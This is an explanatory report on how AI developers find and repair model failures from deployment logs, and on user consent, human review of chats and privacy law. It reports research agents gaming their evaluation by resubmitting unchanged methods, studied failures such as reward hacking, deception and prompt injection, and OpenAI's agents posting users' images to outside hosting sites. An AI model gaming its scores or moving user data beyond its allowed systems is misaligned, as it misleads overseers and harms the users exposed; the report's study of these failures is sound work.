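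The main clue in the logs was that "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in others. OpenAI compared training outputs with and without creature words and found that the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. The habit had also spread to responses without that personality, possibly because OpenAI reused some of the model's own outputs as training examples.

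In mid-March, about four months after it first noticed the pattern, OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But it had already started training GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4. A fix can miss a whole generation of models this way, because a company starts training the next model before it understands the current one's faults. OpenAI would presumably have investigated a dangerous failure faster, although a new failure can look minor at first.

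A developer may also have to wait for enough examples. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025) describes an internal assistant that NVIDIA provides to over 30,000 employees. In the three months after its release, the team collected 495 examples of bad answers, which is five or six a day.

In *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025), a study of customer support, people annotated the model's suggestions during live conversations, recording which response they preferred, why they used it and what knowledge was missing. The developers report that this cut the time between model updates from months to weeks. People who know the right answer can notice a failure, explain it and correct it in one step, which most chatbot users can't do.

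Automatic triggers have delays of their own. *SHERLOCK* (2025) describes a system for managing fraud risk in online shopping that starts retraining when the seven-day average of its main performance score falls 5% below its previous stable level. If the daily score suddenly fell by 10%, the average would take four days to fall by 5%. After one actual trigger, the average climbed for about seven days, but it would take seven days to show the full effect of even an instant repair, so the real recovery may have been faster than the published one.

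### ChatGPT and people in distress

OpenAI's October 2025 update shows how much work a fix can need before training starts. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers three areas: severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on AI. OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing these conversations and what makes an answer good or bad. It used the guides to train the model and to evaluate it.

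OpenAI asked outside specialists to review its definitions. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped with the research by writing ideal answers, analysing and rating the models' answers, or giving general advice. The right answer is less clear here than in the invented date example, where it can be calculated. The clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable only 71–77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from two people tossing coins.

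The table gives OpenAI's estimates of how common each problem is and how much the answers improved. The user and message figures cover possible signs of each problem. For suicide, the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent.

| Area | Weekly users | Messages | Fall in bad answers, real traffic | Fall in bad answers, clinicians' ratings | Score on hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
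| Psychosis and mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

If ChatGPT still had the 500 million weekly users it had in April 2025, 0.15% would be 750,000 people a week. OpenAI warns that these estimates may change materially as it refines its taxonomies and measurement methods, and as users' behaviour changes.

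The clinicians' ratings show the smallest improvement, but they compare the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two measures compare it with the 15 August version of GPT-5. OpenAI did not publish clinicians' ratings of the August model, so nobody outside the company can tell whether its automated graders scored more leniently than the clinicians. The graders also applied the same guides that OpenAI had used in training. OpenAI attributes the 65% fall on self-harm to additional safeguards as well as the new model.

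A rule can also miss something a reader notices. In one of OpenAI's sample answers, a user says they prefer talking to AI, and ChatGPT encourages them to value real people, then ends by asking what makes talking to it "feel easier or better than talking to people". The newsletter Platformer pointed out that this is a strange question for a chatbot trying to reduce someone's dependence on it.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the release date as 3 October. OpenAI says it was already working on distress when it launched GPT-5 in August, so the work took at least seven weeks. It had known about related problems since the GPT-4o update in April. OpenAI doesn't say how it divided the time between writing definitions, making data, training and testing.

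### What automated researchers can speed up

Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied how quickly AI agents can get from a named failure to a better model. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), they gave ten failures to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8:

- sycophancy
- deception
- hallucination
- concealing uncertainty
- reward hacking
- power seeking
- social bias
- privacy violations
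- obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool result
- complying with harmful requests disguised to get past the model's rules

The researchers chose these failures from well-studied problems that public benchmarks could measure, not from deployment logs. The agents therefore started with definitions and tests that a developer working from logs would have to create.

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the research literature. Five others then worked in parallel, proposing and trying out training methods. Each attempt trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. Another model read the agents' code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. A separate program scored the results, and all five agents could see them before their next attempt. A run ended after 48 hours, or earlier if the scores stopped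 improving. At about $4 an hour for each agent, a full run would cost about $960, plus the cost of the processors.

Each benchmark score is the share of the gap to a perfect result that training closed, so a model that went from 0.6 to 0.9 scored 75%. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that brought no improvement on one benchmark scored zero overall. The best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking, with an average of about 59%. Models trained with these methods also beat the original models on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

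The agents mostly refined known methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference training, mostly DPO, which learns from preference pairs.

Twenty-eight safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. The researchers could not see their results and try again, while the agents made about 150 attempts per failure, and the best of 150 noisy scores will look better than it really is. On the four failures where a human idea worked without harming the model's other abilities, the agents took 8.6 hours to beat it. A fairer test would give the researchers the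 same 48 hours and feedback.

The checks for side effects were fairly loose. Chen and colleagues tested general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, and rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's. If both intervals extended three points either way, a model could lose almost six points and still pass. The researchers also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result.

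In a further test, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, they used about 2,400 examples to close 65% of the gap across all ten failures combined, compared with 72% for the released model. This time they also rejected data that made the model refuse harmless requests more often or get better at recognising tests. However, the agents were trying to improve their results on the same automated audit that produced these scores. Anthropic also notes that the ten failures were narrower than those in real use.

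*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes another agent that reduces sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's rules). Both projects suggest that once a developer has a clear definition of a failure and a reliable test for it, finding a training method may take days. Chen and colleagues list as future work a tool that would turn a few transcripts of a new failure into a realistic test. Log mining needs this step because it produces clusters of transcripts, not tests.

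### The figures that would settle the speed question

| Stage | Published time |
|---|---|
| Noticing | Two or three days for GPT-4o's flattery |
| Diagnosing | About four months for the goblins |
| Agreeing on the right behaviour | No separate figure; clinicians helped OpenAI for "the last few months" |
| Making the data | No separate figure; NVIDIA took three months to collect 495 bad answers |
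| Training | About 30 minutes per attempt on small models, in Chen and colleagues' study |
| Testing | None |
| Release | About 24 hours to restore the older GPT-4o |

Cursor takes about five hours to go from collecting reactions to releasing a new version, but it doesn't start with a named failure, so this figure doesn't measure how long it takes to fix one.

The most important missing figure for log mining is the time between a failure's first appearance and its discovery. A developer can work this out by running the finished grader on older logs. If the date fault first appeared on 1 March and staff found the cluster on 1 June, better clustering might have spared users up to three months of wrong dates. The developer would then need to publish the dates on which it agreed the rubric, finished the data, started training and released the new model, along with the failure's prevalence at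 each date.

Those dates should cover every failure above some agreed prevalence, including the ones the developer never repaired, so that companies can't publish only their quickest successes. If most of the delay came before the rubric, faster training would help little. If it came between the finished data and the release, the release schedule would be the main obstacle, and a quick remedy would matter more.

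### Whether data aimed at clusters works better

Speed matters only if the new data fixes the failure better than ordinary training would. The clearest comparison comes from *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025), which studied a camera-guided robot moving around a simulated office. One model used images from before and after each collision to explain it in writing. Another grouped the explanations into clusters, such as thin protruding objects, blank walls and narrow gaps.

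The researchers then collected 40,000 extra training samples in the parts of the office that matched the clusters. After retraining, the robot's failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. When they instead collected the same number of samples evenly across the office, the rate fell only to 34%. This comparison separates the benefit of targeting the clusters from the benefit of having more data, and published accounts of chatbot retraining usually lack it.

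Gupta and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and they don't say how many runs the percentages are based on. A robot is also an easier case than a chatbot, because a collision is clearly a failure and a demonstration can show the right path. The clusters seem sound, though. In a separate test on videos of kitchen robots, the explanations matched the experts' in 76% of simulated cases and 57% of real ones, as scored by another model. Even so, the clusters from the simulated videos covered all eight types of failure that the experts had defined, so a set of clusters can be complete even when individual explanations are wrong quite often.

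### After the release

A fix lasts if the failure stays rare in real use, the training causes no new faults, and later models don't bring the problem back. OpenAI's distress update is the best public case because the company kept testing the same behaviour in later models.

The October update had small side effects. In OpenAI's tests of disallowed content, 12 of 13 scores rose, and the score for extremism fell from 0.933 to 0.925. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%. That three-point rise is probably not chance, but it may come from changes in the update that were unrelated to distress.

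Part of the improvement disappeared within six weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published on 12 November, compares GPT-5.1 Instant with the October model on the same difficult conversations. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.883 on mental health, down from the October model's 0.944, and 0.945 on emotional reliance, down from 0.986. Bad answers roughly doubled in the first test and quadrupled in the second, although the new model kept about nine-tenths of the gain over the August version. The tests revealed the decline, but OpenAI released the model anyway and said it would keep investigating.

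The fix also didn't reach every model. GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version, scored only 0.466 on mental health, far below the October default model, and GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.684. The August default model scored 0.251, which suggests that OpenAI's quick remedy of sending distressed users to a model like GPT-5 Thinking would have helped, but much less than retraining did.

Scores for self-harm have moved up and down since then. The GPT-5.5 Instant card gives 0.836 for GPT-5.1 Instant, 0.936 for GPT-5.2, 0.884 for GPT-5.3 and 0.878 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on self-harm in long simulated conversations than the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, a statistically significant decline. But OpenAI saw no increase in bad answers during live experiments. Calculator hacking also fell in GPT-5.2 and rose again in GPT-5.4.

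The live result is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose 500 of a million messages in an experiment show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the old model answers 2% of those badly, or 10 messages. If the new model answered 15 badly, the difference could easily be due to chance. OpenAI has acknowledged that its early live measurements have wide margins of error, and in both May and August 2026 it said it would investigate why its live and offline results differ.

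Comparing scores from different system cards can't show whether the problem has come back, because OpenAI changes its tests and graders over time. The August 2025 model scored 0.507 for emotional reliance in October and 0.688 in November, though the model hadn't changed. OpenAI could build a reliable record by using one frozen grader to score every default model since August 2025 on the same conversations, which would show whether a repair had faded. Adding a fresh sample of real traffic after each release would show whether users had started running into the problem in a different form.

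## What users have agreed to, and what exclusions cost

A fresh sample of real traffic can include only chats the company is allowed to use. OpenAI tests new models on chats from users who let it use their data to improve its models, a permission that is on by default. The remaining chats may not show the same failures as the excluded ones.

### What the settings allow

According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, training is on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, through a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". OpenAI doesn't train on data from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise or Edu, or from the API, unless the customer opts in. When an API customer opts in, that single choice lets OpenAI use the shared data to find patterns of use, measure quality, and inform evaluation and training.

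Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* compares the consumer settings of six companies in 2026. Opting out takes about a minute on each service that allows it, but applies only to future chats, so the company can still use earlier ones.

| Service | Training on consumer chats | What opting out leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | On by default | Chats stay in the user's history |
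| Claude (Anthropic) | On by default since 2025 | Anthropic keeps what it has already trained on and deletes new chats after 30 days |
| Gemini (Google) | On by default | Google holds each chat for 72 hours to run the service |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | On by default, except for voice | Microsoft can still use chats for advertising and product improvement |
| Grok (xAI) | On by default, including public posts on X | Earlier posts and chats remain usable |
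| Meta AI | On, with no opt-out in the US | People in the UK and EU can object through a form |

Meta's position depends on the product. Scripps News' *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* describes a "Help improve our AI" switch for Muse, Meta's new agent, and quotes Meta as saying that changing it also affects past interactions. If the switch covers only Muse, both accounts can be right, and Muse users have a stronger opt-out than users of the other five companies' chatbots.

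Opting out of training does not always exclude conversations that a user rates. If a user who has opted out gives an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says it may train on the entire conversation. Someone could spend an hour describing a divorce, give a thumbs-down to a wrong date at the end, and make the whole conversation available for training. OpenAI can therefore train only on the chats these users chose to rate, which are a poor guide to how often the model fails them. Gemini has a similar exception.

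OpenAI doesn't train on temporary chats while they remain temporary, but may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, according to its *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. If the user saves the chat, the account's normal training setting applies. Opting out of training doesn't stop automated scans for safety problems or rule-breaking, as Tom's Guide's *Humans may be reading your ChatGPT prompts* notes. These scans are separate from training, as are the account-linked runs that Anthropic's safety staff make with Clio.

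Users have less control over aggregate study of their chats than over training. Anthropic was already summarising Claude.ai chats with Clio in 2024, when it did not train on them by default, so its permission to study chats did not depend on permission to train. Microsoft's exception for product improvement also suggests that the two permissions are separate. A company may therefore still count or summarise a user's conversations after the user turns off training.

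### The argument over the default

Anthropic did not use consumer chats for training until August 2025, when it changed its terms and gave Free, Pro and Max users until 28 September to accept or decline. According to Engadget, Anthropic can keep conversations for up to five years if users leave the training setting on, and the previous 30-day limit applies if they turn it off.

By keeping chats for five years instead of deleting them after 30 days, Anthropic could find out when a fault first appeared, but the chats are also exposed to leaks, misuse and court orders for about 60 times as long. A company with permission to train on chats doesn't have to do so, and Anthropic's work on sycophancy in 2026 still used synthetic scenarios.

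OpenAI defends its default by saying that people's conversations make its models more accurate, more capable, safer and better at solving those people's particular problems. A stronger argument for opt-out defaults is that, if companies had to ask first, people seeking help with debt, an abortion or a violent partner might be the least likely to share their chats. Without those chats in the logs, the developer wouldn't see where the model fails these users and couldn't correct it. Removing names lowers the risk to each person, and the repaired model helps all users, including those who opted out.

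In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford (2025) compared the privacy policies of six US developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to train on chats by default, and some kept them indefinitely. Four appeared to train on children's chats. The policies often left out essential information, so even a careful reader could not have worked out what would happen to a conversation. King and colleagues want companies to ask before they train on chats and to filter out personal information by default.

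Their central point, which is hard to answer, is that a person who has never heard of a setting hasn't agreed to anything by leaving it on. The chats also contain information about other people, such as a friend whose letter a user pastes in, and no setting lets those people consent or refuse. OpenAI now lets a parent or guardian manage the training setting of a linked teen account, but this helps only families that have linked one.

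A low opt-out rate would be weak evidence that users approve of training on their chats, because defaults can change people's choices a great deal. *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, reports an online survey that asked people whether they would donate their organs. About 42% agreed when they had to opt in, and 82% stayed in when they had to opt out. These figures don't carry over to chat logs. A company could publish the share of active users who have turned training off, by plan and country, but that number would be more informative alongside the share who agree to training when it is off by default.

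The need for volume is a weak argument for collecting chats by default at the largest companies, though developers sometimes make it. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, puts ChatGPT's users at more than 900 million. If each had one chat a week and only 1% agreed to share, OpenAI would still receive 9 million chats a week, and a failure that occurs three times in 100,000 chats would appear about 270 times. Under the same assumptions, a company with a million users would receive 10,000 chats a week and need more than three years to collect 50 cases. An opt-in rule would therefore hinder small developers more than large ones. OpenAI or Google would have to argue instead that the users who opt in don't represent the rest.

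### Project Lily

The same article, published by the news site 404 Media on 14 September 2026, describes what can happen to a chat if the user leaves the setting on. Joseph Cox reported, based on leaked internal documents and real prompts, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors for a project known internally as Lily. They were to read users' conversations, sometimes whole ones, and rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies.

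The work resembles the automated loop in earlier sections, but people do the steps. A reviewer reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user wanted, and scores several candidate answers from 1 to 7. Tom's Guide reports that reviewers score four answers and often earn more than $50 an hour. The scored answers can serve directly as preference pairs for training.

Reviewers look for faults that OpenAI already knows about. They mark down flattery, needless emojis and answers in which ChatGPT claims human experience, such as "As a chef, I like to". But Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* reports that they don't grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes. A reviewer could easily have given a 6 for tone to an answer that said 15 October instead of 13 October. One reviewer also said the guidelines keep changing and often contradict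 each other. That makes the scores unsuitable for measuring how common a failure is, because that requires a fixed rubric.

OpenAI told 404 Media that its Privacy Filter removes names, addresses, emails and phone numbers before reviewers see a chat, and that reviewers don't see usernames. It acknowledged that the filter can miss unusual identifying details or content that is personal in context, especially in short conversations. International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* reports that each chat came with a "user memories summary", an overview of the person's past use of ChatGPT that can include personal context and sometimes location. These summaries restore some of the personal information that the filter removes.

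Cox asked OpenAI whether it had ever told users explicitly that contractors might read their prompts. OpenAI did not answer directly, but after publication it pointed to a page on its website stating that humans may review content to "improve model performance". Despite this disclosure, a person who works with the prompts told 404 Media that users would not imagine this was happening. In some of the chats, people had asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation secret. Those requests are good evidence that some users misunderstood the arrangement, though we can't tell from them how many did.

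Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it, too, uses human review to improve its models, which Tom's Guide says applies when users leave training on. Google displays a notice that people read some saved Gemini chats. The practice also predates Lily. Nieman Lab describes freelance journalists who found work on the platform Outlier. One of them, who came across the job in spring 2024, mostly rated real, anonymised chats from products such as Meta AI and ChatGPT.

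Tamkin and colleagues argued that people shouldn't have to read users' chats. Project Lily shows that a company can summarise chats automatically for one purpose and still pay people to read them for another. A developer that wants to promise users privacy would have to say which of its teams the promise covers.

### The leaked images

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found 53 cases in which its AI agents posted users' ChatGPT images to image-hosting websites. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reports that the agents sent the data out of OpenAI's internal training and testing systems. The images came from users who had not opted out of training. The links weren't publicly listed, but anyone who had one could presumably open it.

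OpenAI called this "not an appropriate use of this data". By the time of the disclosure, it had persuaded the hosts to remove most of the images and was trying to get the rest removed. Mediafax's *OpenAI investighează „zeci” de cazuri*, relaying the BBC, reports that the leak happened before OpenAI introduced new safeguards for training. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, OpenAI declined to say whether the images showed real people or when the agents had posted them.

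The company also said it could not tell the affected users, because its "technical approach and privacy policy" prevent it from "reassociating" the images with the people who supplied them (PetaPixel, *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users*, 2026). OpenAI had removed the links to accounts to protect users, but this also prevented it from warning them after the leak. It would presumably be just as hard to find and delete one person's images on request.

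De-identification is also weaker for photographs than for text. Deleting the file's metadata and the account name still leaves any face, street sign or prescription label in the picture.

The 53 instances may be a tiny share of the images OpenAI holds, but the count is a minimum, because OpenAI said it had identified that many "to date" and expected its wider review to take months. For anyone collecting logs, where the leak happened matters more than its size. Earlier sections described private details escaping through a published cluster title or a model's weights. Here the raw data left through a training system whose agents could reach the internet, and neither a minimum cluster size nor noise in the published results would have stopped that.

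Keeping less data would have reduced the risk to users. Questions written from a description of a fault contain no users' photographs, so an agent that leaked them would have exposed nobody. Business customers' images were also left out of the training data unless an administrator had opted in. The risk fell on consumers who had not changed the default setting.

### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a lawful basis for every use of personal data. Two of its six bases, consent and legitimate interests, could plausibly cover training on chats. Consent has to be an active choice, so leaving a default setting on does not count. A company with an opt-out default in Europe therefore has to rely on legitimate interests. This basis lets it use data without asking if the purpose is legitimate, the use is necessary, and the interests of the people concerned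 don't outweigh that purpose.

People can object to any use of their data that rests on legitimate interests, and the company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds for continuing. Meta offers an objection form in the UK and EU because of this right. Legitimate interests alone are not enough for using information about health, religion or sex life, which requires a further ground, such as explicit consent. Chat logs contain a great deal of this information, and a filter for names and phone numbers does not remove it.

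In *Opinion 28/2024*, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, accepts that AI developers may be able to rely on legitimate interests under these rules, but each case has to pass the full test. The board says regulators should ask what people could reasonably expect and whether the developer could reach the same goal with less personal data. Project Lily is relevant to what people expect, because users who ask a chatbot to keep a secret probably don't expect contractors to read it.

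A developer will struggle to show that it needed corrected chats to repair a fault if synthetic examples written from a short description repair it as well. It has an argument for using the chats on faults that the synthetic examples repair much less well. The comparison of training sets proposed in an earlier section would therefore be useful as legal evidence as well as for engineering.

The board also says that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of getting someone's data out of it, by an attack or through ordinary questions, is insignificant. If a company trains a model unlawfully, its later use of the model may also be unlawful unless the model is anonymous. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR to state that legitimate interests can cover AI development and to give people an unconditional right to object. That would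 make the opt-out approach easier to defend in Europe, but a company could no longer refuse an objection by claiming compelling grounds.

According to Scripps News, no US federal law guarantees a full right to opt out of AI training. Lawsuits on other subjects have affected chat logs, though. In May 2025, The New York Times and other publishers wanted evidence for their copyright claims, and a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The order stopped applying to new chats in late September 2025, and in November the judge ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million de-identified chats.

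A user who deletes a chat or uses a temporary one relies on a 30-day limit that a court can suspend. The court order concerned storage and evidence, and did not permit OpenAI to train on the chats. But it shows that a company can't guarantee it will delete logs it has collected, which is a reason to collect fewer.

### What the missing chats do to the counts

Even a careful study like OpenAI's deployment simulation left out many kinds of conversation. Besides users who had opted out, Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, employees' chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex. They also excluded conversations with file attachments, but only because their software couldn't process them. OpenAI could recover at least that traffic by improving its tools, without needing more permission from users.

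Agent sessions have the opposite gap. OpenAI tested its simulated tools with 120,000 sessions from its own staff, who may give an agent different work, and supervise it more closely, than customers with no AI expertise do.

To correct a measured failure rate for excluded chats, let q be the share of all chats that the study excludes, and k the failure rate in those chats divided by the rate in the chats it includes. The true overall rate is then the measured rate multiplied by 1 + q(k − 1). The table gives this multiplier for some possible values of q and k.

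| Share of chats excluded | Failure half as common there | Twice as common | Five times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

In the invented date example, the grader measured 120 errors per 100,000 responses. If the study had excluded 30% of chats and errors were five times as common in them, the true rate would be 264 per 100,000. If errors were only twice as common, the rate would be 156, which would hardly change the developer's decision to fix the fault. Excluding a small group distorts the overall rate badly only when that group's error rate is very different.

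The overall failure rate can look fine while the excluded group does badly. People who upload a lease and ask when their notice period ends may get wrong dates far more often than people who type a short question, and a study that excludes attachments would miss those errors. A fault that occurs only with attachments would have a measured rate of zero, which no multiplier can correct. Failures in temporary chats could be missed in the same way if people use that mode for their most sensitive questions, which seems likely but needs measuring.

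### WildChat as a consented substitute

Developers can test models on public data without using anyone's private chats. WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and explicitly agreed to let their transcripts be collected and published with identifying details removed, which is much clearer consent than a default setting provides.

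OpenAI tried WildChat as a replacement for its own logs. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues took 100,000 random WildChat conversations, had the newer model regenerate the last answer, and graded the results. The resulting forecasts of failure rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT logs. For a failure with a true rate of 35 per 100,000, an average-sized error would give a forecast of 20 or 61 from recent logs, and 14 or 85 from WildChat.

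Predictions based on WildChat were also right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That's useful for an outside researcher with no logs, but a company deciding on a release would want more accurate predictions.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran a similar test with two more models and looked at where the forecasts failed. Ninety-five percent of the forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, so an individual forecast could still be badly wrong. Forecasts for six kinds of failure that they linked to agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work, had errors about 37 times as large as the rest. About 67% of the WildChat conversations they sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

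GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at about the same rate as in real use, although people had written those messages more than a year before the model existed. Old public chats can therefore sometimes reveal a new fault.

The gap between 1.75 and 2.44 doesn't isolate the effect of asking for consent. WildChat is two to three years older than the traffic it had to predict, and its chats were with older models on a different site. Any of these differences could explain the larger errors. Sheahan and Carroll also suspected that people who volunteer their chats would share fewer sensitive ones, but their test can't separate this from the effect of age. A company could separate them by asking a random sample of current users for explicit permission and forecasting from only those chats. If the error stayed near 1.75, the age of WildChat would be the main problem, and a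 newer public collection would fix it.

Both figures have another limit. Williams and colleagues checked every forecast against real ChatGPT traffic that excluded the same groups of users and chats, so a forecast could match that traffic perfectly and still be wrong about people who opted out.

### Whether people who opt out meet different failures

A company can learn a good deal about how exclusions affect the failures it finds without reading anyone's excluded chats. It could randomly assign new users to a sign-up page with the training switch either on or off by default. Graders would count failures only in chats from users in each group who had the switch on.

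Suppose 90% of the first group leave the switch on, and the grader finds 40 failures per 100,000 chats among them. In the second group, 20% turn it on, and the rate among them is 30. If the people who would opt in are also among those who would not opt out, and everyone chats equally often, the company can calculate the rate for the 70% whose answer depends on the default as (0.9 × 40 − 0.2 × 30) / 0.7, or about 43 per 100,000. An opt-in rule would then have understated how often this failure happens to the people it left out. If the rate were 40 in both groups, the company could switch to asking first and lose almost nothing.

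The experiment would also make opt-in and opt-out rates comparable, since the groups would differ only in the default. Comparing rare failures would require many chats. With 100,000 chats in each group, a difference of 35 failures against 52 could still be chance, but with 300,000 the same rates would give about 105 and 156 failures, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

The experiment gives no information about the remaining 10%, who opt out whatever the default. Some of them had the switch on for a while, so the company could compare their earlier chats with those of users who stayed. It would have to keep the account link for perhaps a month before removing it, long enough to see who left, and each extra week adds risk. The comparison would only be a rough guide, because people may ask different things once they have opted out, or may have opted out because of a bad answer.

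A more direct method is to run a frozen grader on the opted-out chats inside protected hardware, as in Google's system for encrypted uploads, and release only a count with noise added. With a privacy budget of 1 for each chat, the noise would typically shift a count of 35 by only one or two. The company would need to ask these users first, or at least tell them and let them refuse, because they may not see counting as different from what they opted out of. The figures would exclude anyone who refuses, and the company could publish how many do.
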